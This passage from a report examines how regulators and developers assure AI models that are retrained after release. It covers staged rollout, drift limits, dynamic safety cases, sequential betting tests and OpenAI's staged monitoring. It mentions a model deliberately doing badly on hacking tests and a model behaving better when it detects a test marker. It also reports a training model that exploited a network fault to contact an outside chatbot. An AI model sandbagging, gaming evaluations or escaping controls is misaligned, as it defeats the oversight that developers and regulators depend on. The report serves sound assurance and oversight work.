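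If 50 hospitals each retrain the X-ray model every quarter, there will be 200 new versions a year. A hospital that takes 25,000 chest X-rays a year will see about 500 collapsed lungs, so it would need ten months to collect the 412 cases for one local test. By then, it would have retrained the model three times and would no longer be using the version it meant to test. The hospitals' versions would also diverge from each other, which Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish from change over time. A doctor who moves between hospitals would encounter both kinds of variation, and a fault in one hospital's version might reveal little about the others.

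The company could reduce the problem by giving every hospital the same weights and adjusting only the score at which an X-ray moves up the queue at each site. One adjustable number is much easier to test than millions of weights. The company could also require every local version to pass the common test before taking a smaller local test. These measures preserve some of the benefit of local adaptation but allow little independent learning at each site.

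### Aviation and banking

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning avoids most of these difficulties by covering only models that stay frozen in service. A manufacturer can still use flight records to train a successor, but the successor is a new version that needs its own evidence. Models therefore improve more slowly, which is easier to accept for recognising runways, which change little from year to year, than for detecting new kinds of fraud.

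UK bank supervisors leave more to the banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority's 2023 principles for managing model risk, in force since May 2024, do not prohibit models that recalibrate themselves. A bank must rank its models by risk, have people independent of the developers validate them, monitor their performance and revalidate them periodically. The Authority does not approve each recalibration of a fraud model, although a bank needs permission for material changes to the models that determine how much capital it must hold.

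The FDA's method lies between these two. Like the bank principles, it allows changes after release, but the regulator sees the tests and pass marks beforehand. Its main advantage over the banking approach is that a company under commercial pressure cannot lower its standards without asking the regulator. A bank can respond faster to something unexpected, provided its validators are independent enough to object.

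### Models with no fixed use

*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls these plans the "regulatory hinge" for medical AI agents that keep changing after release. That may be true for an agent with a defined job. Every rule in the X-ray plan depends on the model's purpose, which determines whose X-rays belong in the test set, what counts as a right answer and how large a loss is tolerable. A general chatbot, however, may help with homework, a divorce and a tax return, and no test set represents all its uses.

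Testing open-ended answers also requires a judge, and developers increasingly use another language model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on plans sets no validation thresholds for such judges. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests retesting modified devices against benchmarks and asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor. It does not specify what evidence is needed for an update that a language model judge selected.

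A regulator could still approve limits in advance without approving a use. A plan might let a developer retrain a chatbot weekly as long as the chatbot refuses a hidden set of requests for help with weapons, stays as accurate on questions with known answers, and scores below a set limit for sycophancy. This would work for harms that people can name and measure. It would not have stopped OpenAI's April 2025 update unless someone had thought to include a limit on sycophancy.

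Plans could instead cover the products that companies build on a general model. The maker of a tool that summarises medical records can define the tool's users, errors and pass marks, even though the developer of the underlying model cannot. The toolmaker would also need the right to stay on a fixed version of the model while it tested the next one.

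## What does continuous assurance consist of, and what are its limits?

Approval in advance works best for a model with one narrow task. For a general chatbot or a recommender, the developer may need continuous assurance, which means gathering evidence of safety while people use the model and acting on it as it arrives. Developers already use some methods of continuous assurance, but others are only proposals. Most of these methods detect a fault after it has reached someone, so they work badly for harms that are rare, slow to appear or catastrophic.

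| Method | What someone measures | What triggers action | Who acts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release and rollback | Faults among the first users | Too many faults, or one serious one | Developer | In use |
| Update logs and Reward Reports | What changed, and why | An incident or a planned review | Developer, investigators | Logs in use; Reward Reports have worked examples |
| Drift limits | Distance from a tested version | Distance above a limit | Developer, who retests | Proposed |
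| Separate stable parts | Whether the frozen parts still work | A failed check | Developer | Separate filters in use; separation inside a model is experimental |
| Feature tracking | Internal signs of safe behaviour | A feature weakens or disappears | Developer | Proposed |
| Dynamic safety case | The evidence behind each claim | A result outside its limit | Developer, then a reviewer | Demonstrated on a template |
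| Threshold-based disclosure | Changes that matter to users | A change above a threshold | Developer, who tells users | Proposed |
| Sequential testing | Failures among graded outputs | Strong evidence of a high failure rate | Developer or regulator | Tested on datasets |

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, the developer gives a new checkpoint to a small group, looks for faults, and then widens access. The EU's Code of Practice lists this as an example of a safety measure. Samwald and colleagues describe starting with vetted users and expanding access as monitoring results come in.

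OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release, to some of the company's staff, of a model trained to work on long tasks. The release exposed failures that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

A rollout stage has to include enough conversations for a fault to appear. To have a 95% chance that a fault affecting one conversation in 10,000 occurs at least once, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations. If a service handles ten million a day and sends 1% of them to the new checkpoint, collecting that many takes about seven hours, which is longer than Cursor's retraining cycle. Someone also has to recognise the fault when it occurs.

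Rollback restores the old weights but does not remove the data that the withdrawn checkpoint helped produce. If that checkpoint flattered people, their approving replies are still in the records, and the next model may learn from them. The developer has to find and exclude those records, which requires a log of which checkpoint produced each one.

### Update logs and Reward Reports

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model learned during deployment. After an incident, investigators could use them to work out whether the cause lay in the original training, later learning or both. For periodic retraining, a useful log would identify each checkpoint, its parent, its training data and its test results. For online learning, an engineer could save the weights once a day and record every update in order, then replay the updates to reconstruct the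 model as it was at any moment. The reconstruction is exact only if the software gives the same result each time. The log would also contain users' conversations, which some users may want deleted.

A log of data and weights can omit the decision that caused a fault. Cursor's Composer learned to issue broken tool calls because staff had discarded the examples that contained them. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document for recording such decisions. The document sets out what the system is optimising, why the designers chose that goal, what could go wrong, how they will evaluate the system after release, and who will review it. The developer adds to the report with each significant change, so readers can compare what the designers expected with what happened.

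Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic controller. The samples show that the format suits very different systems, but not that it would have caught a fault in time. For a report to have caught the fault at Cursor, someone would have had to realise that discarding invalid examples was a decision about the reward and not just data cleaning.

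### Limits on drift

The Initiative's proposed drift limit would trigger an automatic retest if a deployed model moved too far from its tested version. Some training methods already apply a mild form of this idea by penalising a model for moving away from a reference version. It is hard to choose a measure of distance that reflects how dangerous the changes are.

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model on 10,000 fixed prompts, of which 100 ask for help with weapons. The tested version complies with one of the 100 and the new version with ten. The model has become ten times as likely to help with weapons, but only nine answers (0.09% of the total) have changed in an important way. A harmless change of tone could alter nearly every answer. If the developer used a single measure of overall difference to decide when to retest, it would therefore retest after the change of tone but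 not after the increase in help with weapons.

Separate limits for refusals, accuracy and sycophancy would work better, although they cover only properties that someone thought to measure. The developer should also keep some minimum scores fixed across retests to guard against bio-creep, in which small declines from one version to the next add up.

### Protecting and watching the safe parts of a model

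The Initiative also suggests building models with "stable" components that hold safety behaviour and "plastic" components that learn from users. Developers already do this outside the main model with fixed filters, which can block dangerous requests however the chatbot changes. Evaluators can test such a filter thoroughly because it stays the same. But as the chatbot learns, it may produce kinds of dangerous answers that the filter wasn't trained to recognise.

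Separation inside the model is harder. Low-rank adaptation trains only a small set of added weights, so developers can easily roll back to the exact tested model by switching them off. While the added weights are on, however, they can override any behavior the frozen weights produce, including refusals.

Another option is to monitor the mechanisms behind safe behaviour. Interpretability researchers study how neural networks work internally and look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a concept or function. The Initiative suggests that if researchers had identified 50 features that produce refusals, a developer could check those 50 after every batch of updates. This might take fewer resources than testing thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed.

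A feature can remain active while the rest of the network stops responding to it, so the developer would also have to suppress it in a copy of the model and check that refusals fall. The model might also start refusing by another route, which would cause a false alarm. If the developer trained the model to keep the features active, they could stay active without producing refusals. The Initiative acknowledges that no mature methods exist for tracking features across updates. The closest tested method is probably SafeAnchor, which protects safety-sensitive directions in the weights instead of tracking features.

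### Safety cases that change with the model

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as a report that explains step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases widely. A typical case divides a broad claim, such as "this chatbot will not help anyone attack a power grid", into narrower claims and links each to evidence such as test results.

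*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why retraining causes trouble for this method. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and can mostly leave its safety argument alone until the next design change. AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and when a company builds on someone else's model, the supplier may change it without notice.

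*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes software that keeps the argument up to date. It adapts two ideas from self-driving cars: arguments that a computer can check against the current state of the system, and safety performance indicators, which are measurements with set limits. Suppose the claim about power grids relies on the model completing fewer than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If a new checkpoint completes 24%, the software marks that claim and every claim that depends on it as unsupported. People then have to add a safeguard, find other evidence or withdraw the checkpoint.

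Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated this on a template for offensive cyber capabilities, not on a product in use. The software can detect when a score crosses its limit, but not when the test stops measuring the right thing. If a model learned to recognise the hacking tasks and do badly on them, every claim would still appear supported. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the original argument has to be sound, above all for the most severe risks.

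Lee and colleagues add roles for outsiders. In their design, one tool helps the developer update the case after each test, another lets a government body or accredited reviewer check it, and a registry stores approved versions. This would prevent a developer from quietly rewriting an argument after a bad result. With weekly updates, reviewers would still receive 52 revised cases a year, so they would have to focus on changes to the argument and leave routine new scores to the software.

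### Telling users when a model changes

Users and reviewers need different information. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with a system that reads brain scans of patients who may have had a stroke and recommends treating, transferring or monitoring them. New scanner software changes the images, so the provider retrains the model. Overall accuracy rises slightly and the system stays within its approved limits, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. Four days later, a junior doctor who doesn't know this keeps under observation a patient who should have been transferred, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that its model was within limits and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

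Their remedy starts with a list of measurements, **m**, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight. Large changes move the system to a different level of trustworthiness and lead to reassessment or rollback. For smaller ones, the provider tells users about an update if

Δ(**m**(*t*<sub>0</sub>), **m**(*t*<sub>*i*</sub>)) > ε,

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the date of deployment, *t*<sub>*i*</sub> is the date of the update, Δ is a measure of the difference and ε is the threshold. The simplest Δ adds up the absolute changes. If sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.91, specificity stays the same, and the share of over-75s recommended for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.38, Δ is 0.09. With ε at 0.05, users get a notice. If the provider had not measured transfers among the over-75s, Δ would have been 0.01 and nobody would have heard about the change.

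Doctors would see a one-line banner naming the affected patients, with a short comparison one click away, while auditors would get the full record. The hospital would acknowledge each notice so that investigators could later establish who had been told. Ferrario and Hatherley have not yet tested whether this improves doctors' decisions. The rule also compares every update with the version first deployed, so once a model has passed the threshold, each later update triggers another notice even if it changes almost nothing. Comparing each update with the last version users were told about would avoid this.

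### Testing by betting

Most of these methods need a rule for deciding when failures have become too common. An ordinary statistical test is designed for data that are analyzed once. If a developer repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every day as data accumulate, a false alarm eventually becomes almost certain. A sequential test keeps the overall false-alarm rate within its chosen limit even if the developer checks the data after every new result.

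One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler betting against the claim that the model is good enough. Suppose the tolerated failure rate is 1%, and people grade a random sample of the model's outputs. The gambler starts with £1. Each failure multiplies the money by 3, and each success multiplies it by about 0.98 (exactly 97/99). If the failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 97/99 = 1,

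so the game is fair. If the rate is lower, the gambler loses on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality states that someone playing a fair or losing game has at most a 1% chance of ever turning £1 into £100. The developer can therefore sound the alarm at £100 and have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one, however long the monitoring lasts.

If the true failure rate is 3%, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

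0.03 ln 3 + 0.97 ln(97/99) ≈ 0.0132

per output. Reaching £100 requires growth of ln 100, or about 4.61, which takes about 350 graded outputs on average. (The real average is nearer 380, because the last failure usually carries the money past £100.) By the same calculation, the alarm takes about 130 outputs if the failure rate is 5%, and about 2,300 if it is 2%.

The guarantee against false alarms holds even if the model changes, as long as the chance that the next graded output is a failure, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 1%. The developer can retrain between any two outputs, and the model can even learn from earlier grades, which makes the method unusually well suited to online learning. But an alarm shows only that the failure rate was above 1% at some point, which may have been several checkpoints ago.

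A long good period also makes the alarm slower. After 1,000 outputs at a failure rate of exactly 1%, the gambler typically has about a hundredth of a penny left. If the rate then rises to 3%, the alarm takes about 1,050 more outputs instead of 350. The developer can fix this by topping the money back up to £1 whenever it falls lower, but this weakens the guarantee. With the alarm set at £100, the average wait for a false alarm is then only guaranteed to be at least 100 outputs. Setting the alarm at £100,000 raises that minimum to 100,000 outputs and still detects a 3% failure rate after about 875.

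*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a related method that ignores harmless changes. It calculates a range for the model's error that remains valid however often the developer checks it, and sounds an alarm only when the whole range is above the original error plus a tolerance. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adapts to mild changes in the inputs, such as a slightly older group of patients, and raises an alarm for more serious changes. It can also help to diagnose the problem by distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Both teams tested their methods on real datasets, which is good evidence that the statistics work but doesn't show how well a company would respond to the alarms.

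### When grades are late, missing or wrong

All these calculations assume that someone grades outputs correctly and promptly. If it takes 30 days to learn whether an answer was harmful, a developer with a five-hour cycle will have released 144 more checkpoints by then. A late alarm may still be useful, because a persistent fault in the reward signal could affect all of those checkpoints, but rolling back by one version would not help.

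The alarm may never sound if missing grades are counted as successes. Suppose the true failure rate is 3% but half the failures go unnoticed. The apparent rate is then 1.5%, which is still above the tolerated 1%, but the gambler's money tends to shrink at that rate, and the alarm has at most about a one-in-five chance of ever sounding. This is a particular danger with sycophancy, because people who like being flattered don't report it. Where staff act on a model's predictions, as in a hospital, the recorded outcomes may be wrong too.

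Developers can grade more outputs with a language model as the judge. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes measuring legal compliance continuously instead of giving a verdict at an audit. Her open-source system, govllm, uses a panel of language models, each checking one kind of requirement, such as data protection. The system stops using a model that scores below a minimum, and it asks a person to decide when the judges disagree.

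In Dussert's own test, four small models acting as judges graded 49 prompt-and-answer pairs using yes-or-no checklists. They agreed with the reference answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Dussert chose models that could run on a laptop, and larger ones may well do better.

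Even a fairly good judge slows detection. Suppose it catches 80% of failures but also flags 5% of good answers. When the true failure rate is 1%, it flags 5.75% of answers, and a monitor set to tolerate 1% would sound a false alarm after about 105 answers. The developer can raise the tolerated rate to 5.75% to allow for the judge's errors. But when the true failure rate rises to 3%, the judge flags only 7.25% of answers, and even with the best choice of bet, detecting the difference takes about 2,400 answers instead of 350.

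### Rare and severe harms

At a failure rate of 3%, the model produces about 11 failures by the time the alarm sounds. The number stays nearly the same for much rarer harms. If the tolerated rate is one in a million and the true rate is three in a million, the alarm sounds after about 3.6 million graded outputs, which again include about 11 failures. If the developer grades only 1% of outputs, more than 1,000 people will have received a harmful answer by then.

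Waiting for eleven failures to get a reliable alarm is reasonable when the failures are unhelpful code suggestions, but not when they are successful requests for help with a biological weapon. For harms like that, a developer should act on the first confirmed case, and a sequential test adds little. Developers do better to look for more common warning signs, such as partial answers to dangerous requests, or to provoke the harm in a test before release. Evaluators can ask a model about weapons 10,000 times in an afternoon, while ordinary users might take months to do so.

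### Too many alarms, and what they cost

A large service that tracked 50 kinds of harm across 20 groups of users would need 1,000 monitors. If each had a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the company could expect up to ten false alarms. Setting each monitor to sound at £100,000 instead of £100 would bring the chance of any false alarm back down to 1%. Although this threshold is a thousand times higher, the average number of outputs needed to detect a 3% failure rate would rise only from 350 to about 875.

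Restarting the monitor at every checkpoint can produce more false alarms. With a new checkpoint every five hours, 1,752 separate monitors a year, each with a 1% risk of a false alarm, could produce about 18. A single monitor that runs across all the checkpoints keeps the total risk at 1%, but it cannot identify which checkpoint caused an alarm.

Grading also takes time. Even if graders checked each output for all 50 harms, they would need 875 outputs from each of the 20 groups, or 17,500 in total. At five minutes each, that is nearly 1,500 hours of work. A company could do this once, but not every five hours. Grading the 3.6 million outputs needed for the rare harm would take about 300,000 hours.

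Acting on an alarm can cost much more than detecting the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that after an unreleased model reached external systems during a test in 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards. Such costs give a company a reason to set its alarm thresholds high, so someone outside the company should agree to them before monitoring begins.

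### Models that learn from their tests

Frequent testing gives a retrained model more opportunities to learn from the tests. Measure 3.5 of the Code of Practice addresses this for tests run by outside evaluators. Signatories may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train their models on the test inputs or outputs without the evaluators' express permission. Without this rule, a model could learn the right answers to a set of questions about weapons and score better when retested, but respond no better to differently worded requests.

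For periodic retraining, the rule is easy to follow if the developer can identify the evaluators' accounts and remove their conversations from the training data. Online learning leaves no time to remove them afterwards, so the system has to exclude them as they arrive. It could mark them as tests, but the model must not be able to see the mark, or it could behave better whenever the mark is present. If evaluators want to remain anonymous to the developer, the developer can't exclude their conversations because it doesn't know which ones are tests. An independent body could hold the list of test accounts and filter the data, although the Code does not provide for one.

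The clause also leaves two gaps. It doesn't cover the developer's own tests, which far outnumber the evaluators' tests. It also rightly allows the developer to repair a fault that an evaluator has found, but adjusting the model until it passes the same test would fit it to that test's questions, so evaluators need new questions to check the repair.

### Who gets to see the evidence?

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes "continuous certification", which would let regulators see a model's behaviour in real time. The Code instead requires signatories to assess their models at trigger points they choose. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning the model produces before answering. Signatories need not provide this access for a risk on which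 their model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an approved reference model. They normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Evaluators who rely on the public service can study the model as people use it, but they cannot see the training data, the reward signal or the internal alerts, which could reveal what the next checkpoint is learning. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot that could give evaluators more of this access. Four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. The pilot has procedures for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. It is a promising approach to overseeing retraining, but OpenAI took part voluntarily,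 whereas a regulator could require access from a company that would prefer to refuse.

Real-time access would be of little use if the regulator saw only the company's own dashboard. It might be better for the regulator to choose the random sample, have independent people grade it, and control the threshold that triggers an alarm. The regulator would then need to follow only a few numbers, and the company could not redefine a failure after the results came in.

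### OpenAI's mixture of stages and monitoring

OpenAI now combines reviews at set stages with constant monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

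OpenAI uses different safeguards at each stage. During research, it keeps models off the internet and monitors everything they do, because it doesn't yet trust their training to prevent harm. Before staff use a model for ordinary work, which gives it access to the internet and the company's source code, OpenAI tests its behaviour, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions. Before public release, it runs more tests, reviews the alerts from internal use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. After release, it looks for misuse across many accounts, which can reveal patterns that no single conversation would.

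An incident on 20 September 2026 shows both the value and the limits of monitoring. A model in training exploited a fault in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before staff stopped it. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, although people still need time to decide whether to give that order. For the clearest violations, OpenAI has removed the human decision, and detecting internet access now stops the job automatically.

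Safety cases are less advanced. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings hard-to-predict behaviour, making it difficult to match the rigour of aviation.

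These measures work best against a model that escapes its controls or helps an attacker, because both leave traces a monitor can look for. They are less likely to catch a chatbot that becomes slightly more flattering each week, since it breaks no rules and makes no unauthorized connections. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists post-release monitoring as a source of evidence, but describes the company's approach to assessing harmful manipulation as still in its early stages.

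### What a fixed model makes possible

Point-in-time assurance can establish that a particular model is safe enough before anyone depends on it, which faster monitoring cannot do. The betting test assumes the model is acceptable until evidence shows otherwise. A developer can reverse the bet, releasing a model only if the evidence shows that its failure rate is below 1%. Each success then multiplies the money by about 1.007 and each failure by 0.3. If the true failure rate is 0.3%, reaching £100 takes about 1,350 graded outputs.

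But the reversed test works only if the model stays the same throughout. If the model changes during the test, reaching £100 shows only that the failure rate was below 1% at some point, not that it still is. A sequential test can therefore raise a valid alarm about a changing model, but it can certify only a fixed one. A developer who wants to certify an online learner has to copy its weights, test the copy and release that copy.

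With a fixed model, experts can also spend weeks looking for dangerous abilities, removing the safeguards to test what the model can do without them, and following up strange answers. Continuous monitoring mostly relies on what users ask and on tests that are quick and cheap enough to repeat. But it is much better at detecting changes since the last review and at finding faults that appear only in real use, like those that OpenAI's staff found in the long-running model. Measuring the model's effect on its users still requires a holdout group.

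A release also requires a named person to approve the checkpoint on a certain date, and investigators can later ask what that person knew. With continuous monitoring, the model stays in service unless someone intervenes, so a company can let a worrying trend continue for months without anyone deciding to accept it. Developers can restore individual responsibility by having approval expire on set dates unless a named person renews it. They can then test the renewed version in depth, set drift limits relative to it, and restore it when monitoring raises an alarm.
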